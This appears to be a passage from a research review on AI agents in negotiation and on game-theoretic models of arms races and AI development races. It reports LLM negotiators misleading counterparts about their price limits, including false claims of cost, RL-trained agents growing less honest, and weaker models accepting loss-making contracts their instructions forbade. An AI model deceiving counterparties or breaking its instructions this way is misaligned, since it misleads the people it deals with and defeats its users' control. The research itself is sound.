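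Every model closed between 97.5 and 100 per cent of the deals in every condition, but a gain from trade existed in every trial. For a kilogram of rice, for example, the seller's limit was between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's between $2.10 and $3.00. A price of $2.10 was always acceptable to both, and even an uninformed agent could work this out from the ranges. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, which predicts lost deals, applies only when the ranges overlap, so the high closing rate is not evidence against it. The experiment provides little evidence about overlapping ranges, where private information should do the most damage.

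Bergemann and colleagues did use overlapping ranges. Their agents negotiated over 600 products from Craigslist and Amazon listings. The buyer's limit was above the seller's for 400 of these, and no price suited both for the other 200. The agents didn't know whether a deal was possible. After the seller posted a price, the two took turns for up to ten rounds, and either could walk away. Each of five models played both roles against every model, including itself, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. The table covers the 400 products for which a deal was possible.

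| Model | Deals closed as buyer | Share of gain as buyer | Deals closed as seller | Share of gain as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 98% | 47% | 96% | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 45% | 92% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94% | 34% | 95% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 94% | 35% | 92% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 24% | 95% | 58% |

Overall, the agents missed about 6 per cent of the possible deals. Larsen estimated that at least 17 per cent of used-car negotiations failed even though the buyer valued the car more than the seller did. The two figures are only loosely comparable because the car traders had other customers and other things to do, while the agents lost nothing by haggling to the last round.

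An agent can also fail by agreeing when it shouldn't. If the seller values an item more than the buyer does, any sale destroys value, and at least one side loses. Most models rarely made this mistake, but o3 as a buyer got sellers to agree in 5 per cent of the cases where no good deal existed. GPT-4.1 sold to o3 below its own limit in 11.5 per cent of these cases, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 9.5 per cent. When both sides were o3, the seller never sold below its limit.

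### Which strategies did well

OpenAI's o3 got the best prices and made the most deals, both as a seller and as a buyer, although a tough bargainer might be expected to make fewer deals. As a seller, it opened at about three times its limit, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then gave up an average of 55 per cent of the remaining gap between its price and its limit each round, conceding faster than any other seller. With a limit of $100, it would open at about $304 and, at that rate, come down to $192 and then $141. As a buyer, it conceded more slowly than any other model.

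The high opening offer gave o3 room to find out how much each buyer would pay. It kept 88 per cent of the gain when selling to Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only 68 per cent when selling to a copy of itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro conceded more slowly as a seller, so it also kept a large share of the gain but closed the fewest deals.

Being accommodating did not help buyers. As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest and ended its negotiations soonest, and it had the lowest share and the lowest deal rate. It did much better as a seller, so this finding may not apply to sellers.

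All five models are now old, and five are too few to separate the effect of a strategy from the effects of the models' other differences. The prompt also advised the agents to open ambitiously and make smaller and smaller concessions, so the ranking partly reflects how well each model followed this advice.

### Knowing more and getting less

Models in which only one side has private information often predict that the informed side will get most of the gain, but Miceli-Barone and colleagues found the opposite. The table shows the buyer's share of the available gain.

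| Model | Both informed | Only seller informed | Only buyer informed | Neither informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 70% | 32% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 69% | 35% | 52% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53% | 66% | 37% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50% | 59% | 33% | 44% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 58% | 35% | 40% |

A buyer that knows only that the seller's limit is between $1.20 and $2.10 may open at $1.30. If the limit is actually $1.80, the seller won't accept this bid, but the buyer doesn't know that. Uninformed agents opened beyond the other side's true limit in about two thirds of trials, compared with 5 to 7 per cent of trials in which both agents were informed. They later conceded more than informed agents usually did, but still got better deals.

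The informed agents made less aggressive opening offers and conceded more than they did when both sides were informed. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that knowing a deal is possible may make an agent settle for it. They compare the other side's ignorance to committing to a tough position, an idea that goes back to Schelling.

The informed agents tried to mislead. An AI judge rated how truthful they were about their own limits from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (full openness), with 1 for misleading but technically true statements and 2 for withholding information without lying. Informed agents averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 for every model. In one negotiation, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller with a limit of $1.29 called $1.95 a "fair price". The uninformed agents were mildly trusting, averaging between 2.3 and 2.7 on a scale where 2 meant weighing the other side's claims critically and 3 meant tending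 to trust them.

But misleading the other side did not visibly benefit the informed agents. When agents could exchange only offers and no messages, the uninformed GPT-5.2 buyer lost about half of its advantage, while the uninformed seller kept nearly all of its own. Most of the effect therefore came from the prices the agents offered.

The exact honesty scores are uncertain, because a second AI judge distinguished lying from misleading differently, and the only human check was one author's rating of 20 trials. The prices don't depend on any judge, but the models played only against copies of themselves, and an older, smaller Qwen model did not show the reversal. Also, the prediction that informed agents gain comes from somewhat different bargaining procedures.

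### Delay and mimicry in a supply chain

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) calculated their game's equilibrium in advance so they could compare the agents' behaviour with it step by step. A buyer and a seller negotiated a contract that set a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knew whether demand for the product was high, averaging 80 units, or low, averaging 40. The seller thought the two levels equally likely. A contract could benefit both sides in either case.

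A buyer with high demand has a reason to pretend that demand is low, since the seller would then ask for less money. A buyer whose demand really is low can prove it with a costly signal, such as proposing a quantity too small to suit a high-demand buyer. In equilibrium, the agents agree within two rounds, and in 1.25 rounds on average. If the buyer makes the first offer, they agree in round one. If the seller does, a high-demand buyer accepts in round one, while a low-demand buyer makes a counteroffer that the seller accepts in round two.

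In the core experiment of a study covering 9,840 negotiations, nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargained for an average of 2.98 rounds. They reached agreement in 98.9 per cent of cases and secured 95 per cent of the possible gain before accounting for delay. Each round of delay reduced the value of a deal, which left only 66 per cent of the possible gain, compared with 96 per cent in equilibrium. The prompt set the size of this reduction. Real agents exchange offers in seconds, so they would lose this much only if people had to approve every offer.

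The most capable models took the most rounds to reach a contract and wrote the best ones. Sellers that moved first typically proposed about 60 units, the average of high and low demand, instead of an offer that high-demand and low-demand buyers would respond to differently. They then had to search for a suitable contract by trial and error.

Liang and Xu classified the agents' reasoning turn by turn and found that high-demand buyers rarely imitated low-demand ones, doing so in 14 per cent of turns on average. Low-demand buyers tried to signal their type in 65 per cent. This is the direction the theory predicts, but the buyers didn't respond to incentives as predicted, because impatient buyers mimicked least when they should have mimicked most. When high-demand buyers made the first offer, they proposed 78 units on average, which effectively revealed their type to the seller.

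The agents also divided the gain more evenly than the equilibrium predicts. When the seller was much more patient, the buyer got 40 per cent of the gain instead of the predicted 13 or so. When the buyer was much more patient, it got 71 per cent instead of the predicted 91 or so.

The outcome also depended on which company had made the model, a factor the theory does not include. When both sides used the same model, buyers got 40 per cent of the gain on average with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's Qwen. The strongest Qwen model kept only 27 per cent of the gain when selling to the other companies' strongest models. The three companies' weakest models together agreed to loss-making contracts in 19 per cent of negotiations, although their instructions forbade it. The strongest models never did so against copies of themselves, and only three of their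 1,440 negotiations with one another ended in such a contract.

### Finding value and capturing it

If private information makes bargaining fail, telling the agents more should help. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Should Know What?* with ten models, changing only what the agents knew. With the least disclosure, agents knew only their own values or costs. With coarse disclosure, they also received a hint, such as which goods the other side preferred. With full disclosure, they saw the other side's exact values or costs. Each agent was told to maximise its own gain.

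An agent can use information to find a deal that creates more value and to work out how much of that value it can capture. One of the swaps in the experiment illustrates the difference. Agent A has three units of X and one of Y, and agent B has one unit of X and three of Y. A values each X at 45 and each Y at 55, while B values each X at 95 and each Y at 5.

| A gives | B gives | A's gain | B's gain | Total gain |
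|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 X | 3 Y | 30 | 270 | 300 |
| 2 X | 3 Y | 75 | 175 | 250 |
| 1 X | 3 Y | 120 | 80 | 200 |

If A knows only that B prefers X, an even exchange is an obvious offer and creates the most value, but if A knows the exact numbers, it can work out that B would still gain by giving up three Y for one X. That swap gives A a larger share of a smaller total. Both would have been better off with an even exchange plus a payment from B to A. If payments aren't possible, the one-for-three swap is on the Pareto frontier, so it isn't a conflict under the definition used here.

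The next table shows the gains the agents achieved as a percentage of the maximum, in these swaps and in auctions.

| Setting | Model | Coarse disclosure | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| Swaps | GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Swaps | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| Auctions | GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Auctions | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| Auctions | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
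| Auctions | Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

In the swaps, Claude Sonnet 5 had trouble finding good exchanges, so exact values helped it. GPT-6 Sol already found good exchanges with coarse disclosure, and it used the exact values to ask for more. Where the second mover had more room to do this, GPT-6 Sol's second mover gained 11 percentage points and the first mover lost 22. With ten goods instead of two, good exchanges were harder to find, and full disclosure improved the results of nine of the ten models.

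The effect of the information also depended on who received it. In a further test, a third copy of the model saw the values and proposed a swap intended to maximise the total gain. The two agents could only accept or reject it. With exact values, this mediation brought the total gain close to the maximum, although the same information had made direct negotiation worse.

The losses were largest in the auctions. Three buyers and three sellers each named a single price, without talking or getting a second chance. The rules matched the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the next highest with the next lowest, and so on, and a pair traded only if the bid was at least as high as the asking price. Under full disclosure, sellers running on every model set asking prices further above their costs, and nearly all buyers bid further below their values. Suppose a buyer values the good at 80 and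 the seller's cost is 30. If both know this, the buyer may bid 45 and the seller may ask for 65, each hoping that the other will give way, and they then fail to trade. Disclosure did the most harm to the deals with the most to gain, because the buyer and seller had more to fight over.

Private information can't explain these failures, since neither agent had any. If both had named 55, neither would have gained by changing its price, so this looks like a failure to coordinate. Theory does not determine which price two such agents should expect. A coarse hint may have worked better because it gave them less reason to aim high.

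Bargaining over a single good came closer to textbook predictions. Under coarse disclosure, both sides knew that some price would benefit them both, but not what it was. With six messages, two Grok 4.7 agents still failed to agree in 20 per cent of negotiations. Under full disclosure they always agreed, but the deals were less fair. Whoever started could also make the last offer, and so could insist on almost all of the gain from the trade. Grok 4.7 sellers got 99 per cent of the gain when they started and 17 per cent when the buyer did. Claude Opus 5.5 agents had the same advantage when they started but divided the gain almost equally.

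A false claim about cost can prevent a deal. In one negotiation, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller had a cost of 22.4 and a GPT-5.1 buyer valued the good at 26.6, and neither knew the other's number. The seller worked out privately that an offer of 25 would earn it 2.6, but told the buyer that 25 was below its cost. The buyer inferred that the seller's cost was probably somewhat higher than 25 and made a last offer of 26. The seller said this was also below its cost and refused, though both sides would have gained from that price.

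In these auctions, unlike in the grocery trials, agents benefited from having more information. When only the buyers or only the sellers saw the exact values, that side got a larger share in all four models tested. The results may differ because an informed agent that names a single price has no later rounds in which to make concessions.

Erdogan and colleagues ran every model at a low reasoning setting and chose markets to bring out particular problems, so these effects may differ in size in real trade. Some of them persist when different models are paired. In all six pairings of four models, full disclosure lowered the gains from auctions by 5 to 15 percentage points.

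### Markets with many traders

Real users have more than one possible partner and don't give their agents an exact price limit. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let Claude agents trade their belongings for a week in December 2025. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy and at what price. The agents then posted offers and haggled without consulting their users again. They closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

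Anthropic also ran three copies of the market in which no goods changed hands. In two of them, it randomly assigned each person's agent to run on Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. A broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and for $38 when Haiku did. People with Haiku agents didn't notice their disadvantage, and participants rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices or sales.

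The agents were also more open than they should have been in theory. The agent that bought the bike for $65 began by announcing that it could spend up to $100 on one, although Anthropic had given everyone that budget. Such openness may be harmless among colleagues who volunteered for an experiment and all used Claude, but it would be costly against a seller that took advantage of it. The number of completed deals also doesn't measure how many good ones the agents missed.

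*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market from Microsoft in which agents for up to 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses. A customer might want a particular dish at a restaurant with live music, and the customer's agent had to ask a restaurant whether it had live music. When given a list of the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. They did worse with an ordinary search, and worse still with longer lists of results. Most models contacted only a few of the businesses on the list.

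All the models tested tended to accept the first proposal they received, so a fast reply was 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a better offer. The businesses here would gladly have disclosed the facts, but customers missed good deals because their agents stopped looking. In a market like this, that may cost customers more than hard bargaining does.

### Training agents for profit

In most of these experiments, the models failed to exploit what they knew, seldom imitated other types and divided gains more evenly than equilibrium predicts. Each of these departures from rational bargaining makes a failed deal less likely. The high deal rates may therefore depend on behavior that developers will want to remove, since a user who pays for a negotiator wants a good price.

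Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested this by using reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, a small model, on the same kind of haggling. The reward was the agent's share of the gain, or zero if there was no deal. Training only the buyer moved prices in its favour by 45 per cent of the available gain when it knew the seller's limit and the seller didn't know the buyer's. Training only the seller moved them in the seller's favour by 35 or 47 per cent, depending on the training method. In the 47 per cent case, the average price was above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money on average.

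The trained agents also became less honest, by 0.35 points for buyers and up to 0.72 for sellers on the four-point scale. Deception was not part of the reward. The trained buyer's better prices almost disappeared when the researchers removed its messages. The trained seller still demanded high prices without messages, but in one condition its deal rate fell from 63 to 2.5 per cent.

After one model trained by playing both roles against itself, the two sides closed fewer deals than before. Their combined share of the available gain fell by up to 14 percentage points. The messages stayed as bland and polite as before training, but the offers went past the other side's limit. These losses were avoidable despite the private information, because every trial had a price that was sure to suit both sides.

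Bergemann and colleagues obtained a different result with Qwen3 models of 8 and 14 billion parameters. They first trained the models to imitate negotiations between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, then used reinforcement learning against a fixed opponent, GPT-4.1. Imitation made the models bargain harder. As a seller facing GPT-4.1, the larger model closed 97 per cent of the possible deals before imitation and 49 per cent after it, but kept more of the gain when it did sell. Reinforcement learning returned its deal rate to 99 per cent and its share of the gain to 40 per cent, almost exactly where it had started.

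Conceding was profitable for this seller, because an agent that sells half as often needs twice the margin to earn as much. But reinforcement learning also halved the smaller model's share as a buyer, from 41 to 20 per cent, a loss that extra deals could not have made up for. The reward partly explains this, since more than half of the available points were for correctly written commands and consistent offers, and a deal at a loss scored the same on profit as walking away. The smaller model therefore learned to close deals, including bad ones. When selling to the unfamiliar o3-mini with no good deal available, it sold at a loss in 6.5 per cent of cases, up from 0.25 per cent before reinforcement learning.

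Training for profit can thus make agents bargain harder or softer, depending on how tough they are at the start, whom they practise against and what earns a reward. The evidence comes from small models, and Miceli-Barone and colleagues had switched off their model's reasoning, so stronger models might learn to stop pushing before they lose the deal. But the developer of a single agent has little reason to delay such training, because in the grocery trials, training one side raised that side's profit, and the two sides' combined profit fell only once both had been trained.

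## Social dilemmas in which agents are unsure of each other

Being unsure of the other side may lose a negotiator a deal, but it can do more damage in a social dilemma because it gives agents a reason to defect even when they would rather cooperate. Private information and the temptation to defect can together cause conflicts that neither would cause alone. Agents tempted to defect would often still manage to cooperate if they could see one another's motives and actions, and agents that shared a goal would have little to fear from one another's secrets.

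### The security dilemma

Thomas Hobbes named fear, which he called "diffidence", as one of three principal causes of quarrel (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011, *The Hobbesian Trap*). A country that buys weapons only to protect itself makes its neighbours less safe, because most weapons can be used for attack as well as defence. If the neighbours arm in response, all of them have paid for weapons and none is safer. Political scientists call this the security dilemma.

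Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, describe two earlier models of arms races. In 1978, Robert Jervis modelled them as a stag hunt, in which each state would most like neither to arm but prefers to arm if it expects the other to. Jervis attributed arms races partly to irrationality, since states that understood their situation should be able to avoid them. In 1997, Andrew Kydd added private information. In Kydd's model, some states are greedy and want war, others only want security, and a state can't tell which kind it faces. If greedy states are rare enough, the others have no reason to arm. Baliga and Sjöström showed that this result can fail when states' motives differ by degrees.

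### How fear spreads

Suppose two agents each choose between arming and restraint, without seeing the other's choice. The table shows what an agent gets.

| | The other shows restraint | The other arms |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | 3 | 0 |
| Arming | 2 + t | 1 + t |

Here t is a private benefit from arming, such as the support of voters who work in weapons factories. Each agent knows its own t but knows only that the other's is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.25.

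An agent whose t is above 1 prefers to arm whatever the other does. Only 20 per cent of agents are like this. The rest would show restraint if they were sure the other would too.

If an agent thinks the other will arm with probability q, it expects 2 + t − q from arming and 3 − 3q from restraint. It therefore arms if t is greater than 1 − 2q. Fear then spreads as follows:

1. The 20 per cent whose t is above 1 arm in any case.
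2. Everyone can work this out, so q is at least 0.2. Agents whose t is above 0.6 now arm as well, which brings the total to 52 per cent.
3. With q at 0.52 or more, 1 − 2q is below zero, so everyone arms.

These are steps in the agents' reasoning, so they can all happen before anyone buys a weapon. In 64 per cent of pairs, neither agent's t is above 1, and both could have shown restraint if they had known this about each other. Two agents with a t of 0.5, for example, each get 1.5 instead of 3.

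Making aggressive agents rarer does not necessarily help. If t can be at most 1.01, only 1 per cent of agents prefer to arm whatever happens. The share that arms still grows from 1 per cent to 3, 7, 15, 30 and 60 per cent, and then to everyone.

Whether agents can show restraint depends on how many are nearly aggressive enough to arm. Suppose 20 per cent still have a t above 1, but everyone else's is below 0.5. At a 20 per cent risk, agents arm only if their t is above 0.6, so the other 80 per cent can show restraint. This is like Kydd's model, where a wide gap separates greedy states from peaceful ones.

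Baliga and Sjöström give a general condition under which every agent arms. Let c be an agent's private cost of arming, d its loss if it is unarmed when the other arms, and F(c) the share of agents whose cost is c or less. If everyone with a lower cost arms, an agent that stays unarmed expects to lose F(c)d. When this expected loss is at least c for every possible cost, the only equilibrium is for everyone to arm, however small the advantage of being the only one armed. The condition holds when all costs from zero up to some maximum below d are equally likely, but fails when low costs are rare enough.

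Fear spreads this way only if both sides are unsure of each other. In the example, suppose everyone knew that A's t was 0.2. A would show restraint despite a 20 per cent risk that B was aggressive. Knowing this, B would arm only if its own t was above 1.

### When talk can stop the spiral

Baliga and Sjöström found an equilibrium in which cheap talk prevents most arms races, even though talking seems unlikely to help when each agent, like the stag hunters, gains from the other's restraint whatever it plans to do itself.

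Suppose arming costs an agent between 0 and 1, with all costs equally likely, and an agent loses 2 if it is unarmed when the other arms. An agent gains 0.012 from being the only one armed, so about 1 per cent of agents would arm against an unarmed opponent. Yet every agent arms if they cannot talk beforehand. When they can talk, each first says "dove" or "hawk".

| Type of agent | Cost of arming | Share of agents | Message | If both say "dove" |
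|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very tough | Below 0.075 | 7.5% | Dove | Arms |
| Fairly tough | 0.075 to 0.2 | 12.5% | Hawk | – |
| Normal | Above 0.2 | 80% | Dove | Stays unarmed |

If both agents say "hawk", neither arms, but if one says "hawk" and the other says "dove", both arm. Both agents stay unarmed in 66 per cent of cases.

Very tough agents say "dove" because they want to arm against an unarmed opponent. Normal agents say it because "hawk" would usually start an arms race, which would cause them a large loss. Fairly tough agents care most about knowing what the other will do. An agent whose cost is 0.15 loses 0.13 on average if it says "hawk". If it said "dove", it would lose 0.14 if it then armed and 0.17 if it then trusted the other side.

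Normal agents can trust a "dove" because the fairly tough agents have identified themselves. This leaves a gap between the very tough agents and the normal ones, so fear can't spread from one group to the other. A normal agent that trusts a very tough one loses 2, but this happens rarely enough for trust to be worthwhile.

Baliga and Sjöström proved that arms races become very rare in such an equilibrium if the advantage of being the only one armed is small enough. The proof doesn't cover the earlier example, where 20 per cent of agents are aggressive. With those payoffs, no division into three such groups gives every agent a reason to send its assigned message. There is also always an equilibrium in which agents ignore all messages.

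Baliga and Sjöström give historical examples of each kind of message. They count the 1935 naval accord, in which Hitler agreed to limit the German fleet to 35 per cent of the size of the British fleet, as an insincere "dove". They place Ronald Reagan, who called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later reached arms control agreements with it, among the hawks. These cases illustrate the theory but do not test it, because they were not chosen at random and the leaders' motives are open to dispute.

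The theory also assumes that most states would rather not arm if others didn't. During the Cold War, deterrence advocates argued that the real danger was an aggressor who had not been frightened enough, and recommended toughness instead of reassurance. Baliga and Sjöström acknowledge that their model can't settle this dispute, because it assumes that distrust is the problem. If striking first brings a large advantage, the game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma, and talk no longer helps.

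### Mistakes that look like betrayal

Agents may also be unsure of what others have done. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) builds on Acemoglu and Wolitzky's 2014 model, in which members of two groups repeatedly play a stag hunt. A few members may be hostile, and everyone's view of past behaviour is unreliable. If a peaceful group seems to have attacked, the other group can respond defensively. That response looks like aggression in turn, and the groups enter a cycle of distrust.

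Errors have a similar effect in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose the two factories from earlier play tit-for-tat, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, but a valve occasionally fails and a factory dumps its waste by accident. If A dumps by accident this year, B dumps next year, while A copies B's previous move and treats its waste. The year after that, A dumps and B treats. They keep taking turns dumping, and each averages 2.5 a year.

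A second accident is equally likely to restore cooperation or to make both dump every year. A further accident during mutual dumping makes them take turns again. In the long run, they both treat their waste a quarter of the time, take turns half the time, and both dump a quarter of the time. Each averages

¼ × 3 + ½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25,

the same as if each tossed a coin every year to decide whether to dump. Making accidents rarer only makes each phase last longer. Permanent retaliation does even worse, since the first accident ends cooperation for good.

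A more forgiving strategy sometimes ignores the other side's dumping. Baumann (2022) notes in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* that forgiving versions of tit-for-tat can outperform the original because they keep a single defection from causing escalating retaliation. In the next table, each factory does the opposite of what it intends 1 per cent of the time. The last column shows what a factory would gain by dumping once on purpose and then going back to treating its waste, if it valued next year as much as this one and no accidents occurred.

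| Share of dumping forgiven | Average payoff if both forgive this often | Gain from dumping once on purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.25 | −1.00 |
| 10% | 2.91 | −0.70 |
| 25% | 2.96 | −0.25 |
| 33% | 2.97 | 0 |
| 50% | 2.98 | 0.50 |

Forgiving just one case in ten recovers most of the loss, but forgiving more than one in three makes deliberate dumping profitable, because a factory that dumps gains 2 at once and loses 3 the next year only if the other side retaliates. Less patient agents must be forgiven less often. If next year counts for only 0.8 as much as this year, a factory can forgive at most one case in six.

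These figures assume that each side can see what the other did, but not necessarily whether it was deliberate. When an accident escalated an attack in Payne's simulated nuclear crises, the rivals also had difficulty telling whether the escalation was deliberate.

### Why punishment falls on the innocent

Sometimes agents can't see one another's actions. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) analyses a case in which several firms keep their output low so that prices stay high. Each firm sees the market price but not how much the others sell, so it can't tell whether a low price means that a rival has secretly sold more or only that demand was weak. In Green and Porter's equilibrium, a price below a certain level triggers a price war, in which all the firms raise their output for a fixed time before cutting it again. Nobody cheats in this equilibrium,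 so weak demand causes every price war. The price wars are wasteful only from the firms' point of view, because customers benefit from low prices.

The factories could be in the same position if each saw only the state of the river. Suppose bad weather fouls the river in 10 per cent of years when both treat their waste, and the river is foul in 60 per cent of years when one factory dumps. After a foul year, both dump for a fixed number of years and then start treating again. Each factory values a payoff next year at 0.9 of the same payoff today. The table shows each factory's average payoff, discounted at this rate, if neither cheats.

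| Years of dumping after a foul year | Average payoff | Does this deter cheating? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | No |
| 3 | 2.61 | No, but only just |
| 4 | 2.53 | Yes |
| 10 | 2.26 | Yes |
| Forever | 2.05 | Yes |

With a four-year punishment, neither factory has a reason to cheat, so when the river turns foul, both can be sure that the weather caused it. They still have to carry out the punishment, because if they skipped it whenever they believed that nobody had cheated, they would skip it every time, and secret dumping would go unpunished.

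Shorter punishments waste less, but they must be long enough to outweigh the gain from cheating. Better information reduces the waste further. If the river were foul in 1 per cent of years without dumping and 99 per cent with it, two years of punishment would be enough and the average payoff would rise to 2.97. Almost all of the loss in this example therefore comes from the factories' inability to observe each other, although they need punishments only because each would gain by dumping.

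### Races for dangerous technology

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build a powerful AI system and finds that the danger can grow as the teams learn more about one another.

In the model, each team has a capability x, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest x − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins and its system works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival builds a working system. The number e measures hostility, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

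With two teams, the equilibrium levels of safety depend on what they know. Safety can't exceed 1, whatever the formula gives.

- If neither knows any team's capability, even its own, both choose s = μ/2e.
- If each knows only its own capability, it chooses s = x/(1 + e).
- If both know both capabilities, the winner's safety is the gap between them divided by e.

Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the following risks of disaster.

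| Hostility (e) | Highest capability (μ) | Neither knows anything | Each knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Suppose e is 1, μ is 2, and the two teams' capabilities are 1.8 and 1.7. If each team knows only its own capability, both believe they are probably ahead, and the winner chooses a safety level of 0.9. If they know how close they are, the winner's safety level falls to 0.1, because at any higher level the second team would gain by lowering its own safety to overtake.

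Public knowledge has the opposite effect when the teams' capabilities are far apart. When the capabilities are 1.4 and 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.7 if it knows only its own capability, but takes every precaution if it knows both, because the other team can't catch up.

When capabilities are private, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When capabilities are public, any close race is dangerous. Whether openness is more dangerous than secrecy thus depends on how often both teams are weak and how often they are close in capability. As μ grows, the chance that both are weak falls faster than the chance that they are close. For e = 0.5, openness becomes more dangerous than secrecy once μ exceeds about 1.67.

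Adding teams increases the danger when capabilities are public or completely unknown, but can reduce it when capabilities are private and μ is high, because a weak team is then less likely to win. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a newer model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which dividing an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed.

### Adding luck to the race

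In Armstrong and colleagues' model, any lead guarantees victory. In Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), the leader can lose by chance. A state that leads by k after both have chosen their safety levels wins with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐᵏ), where e is now the mathematical constant and m measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.5 gives a 62 per cent chance of winning if m is 1, and a 95 per cent chance if m is 6.

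Races are usually more dangerous when small leads are decisive, because cutting corners then has a bigger effect on who wins. Only in such races is public knowledge of capabilities riskier than private knowledge. In one of Emery-Xu and colleagues' examples, with high hostility, public knowledge becomes riskier when m, which measures how decisive a small lead is, reaches 6. Below that, two states that know they are level have less to gain from cutting corners, and states that know they are far apart still compete less. Armstrong and colleagues' warning about openness therefore applies mainly to close races between hostile rivals in which a small lead is likely to decide the winner.

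Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's tests can cause a disaster too. Both sides then take fewer precautions, because each bears the full burden of its own caution but shares the benefit with the other.

They compare their results with several historical races. In 1957, Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", apparently hoping that the Americans would give up the race. The United States could not check this claim and built missiles faster. By 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 publicly showed that the two countries were close and set off the space race. South Africa kept its nuclear weapons secret and did not provoke a similar race with its rivals.

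The comparisons are loose. The missile case shows a rush to build weapons, whereas the model is about accidents caused by neglecting safety. The countries also differed in many ways besides what they knew about each other.

### When rivals can respond

In these race models, each side chooses its level of safety once, so it can use information to compete but can't respond to a rival's restraint by holding back too. Two models by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh let firms respond to each other over time.

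*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms developing a technology that could cause a disaster and end both firms' profits. Either firm can stop, but it can't start again. Once the risk is high enough, each would rather stop if the other did. If they see each other's decisions immediately and know that both are rational, they never race beyond that point.

If news that a firm has stopped travels slowly, its rival may keep pulling ahead for a long time while the danger continues. Racing until disaster strikes can then be an equilibrium. In one numerical example, it is an equilibrium if the news takes more than 15 periods on average to arrive.

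The firms may also doubt each other's rationality. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a rival might be a type that never stops. If trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, faster news can do harm before it does good.

| Average delay before a firm learns of a stop | What can happen |
|---|---|
| More than 2.3 periods | Rational firms may stop together at once, or race forever |
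| Between 0.6 and 2.3 periods | Both firms always race until disaster |
| Less than 0.6 periods | Stopping first can pay, and rational firms may stop together |

When news is slow, waiting to see whether the other firm has stopped is dangerous, so rational firms may be willing to stop at an agreed time without proof. Somewhat faster news makes waiting safer, so each firm waits for proof that the other has stopped, and neither stops. When news is faster still, a firm can risk stopping first and rely on a rational rival to follow.

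In September 2026, the heads of several American AI companies supported slowing development so that safety research could catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two profit-seeking firms could slow down without government intervention. In a model where firms can slow down and speed up again, safety improves at a steady rate, and disaster is possible whenever the more advanced firm's technology is ahead of safety. Each firm keeps pace with safety because it expects the other to start racing if it moves ahead.

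Secrecy weakens this threat. If rivals see a new system only when a firm deploys it, the firm can race in secret and build a lead before they respond. The amount of secrecy that restraint can survive depends on the risk. The model gives the limits below, assuming that a year of development at full speed multiplies a firm's profits by about 1.65 and cuts its rival's by a third, that safety advances half as fast as technology can, and that firms discount the future at 20 per cent a year.

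| Disaster rate while technology is ahead of safety | Longest delay before rivals see progress |
|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Restraint fails at any delay |
| 7% a year | 8 months |
| 10% a year | 20 months |
| 15% a year | 3.6 years |
| 25% a year or more | Restraint can survive any delay |

Racing remains an equilibrium at every delay, so meeting these limits makes restraint possible but not certain. The model also assumes that hidden systems cause no risk until a firm deploys them. If a system could do harm inside the firm before deployment, secrecy would be more dangerous than the table shows.

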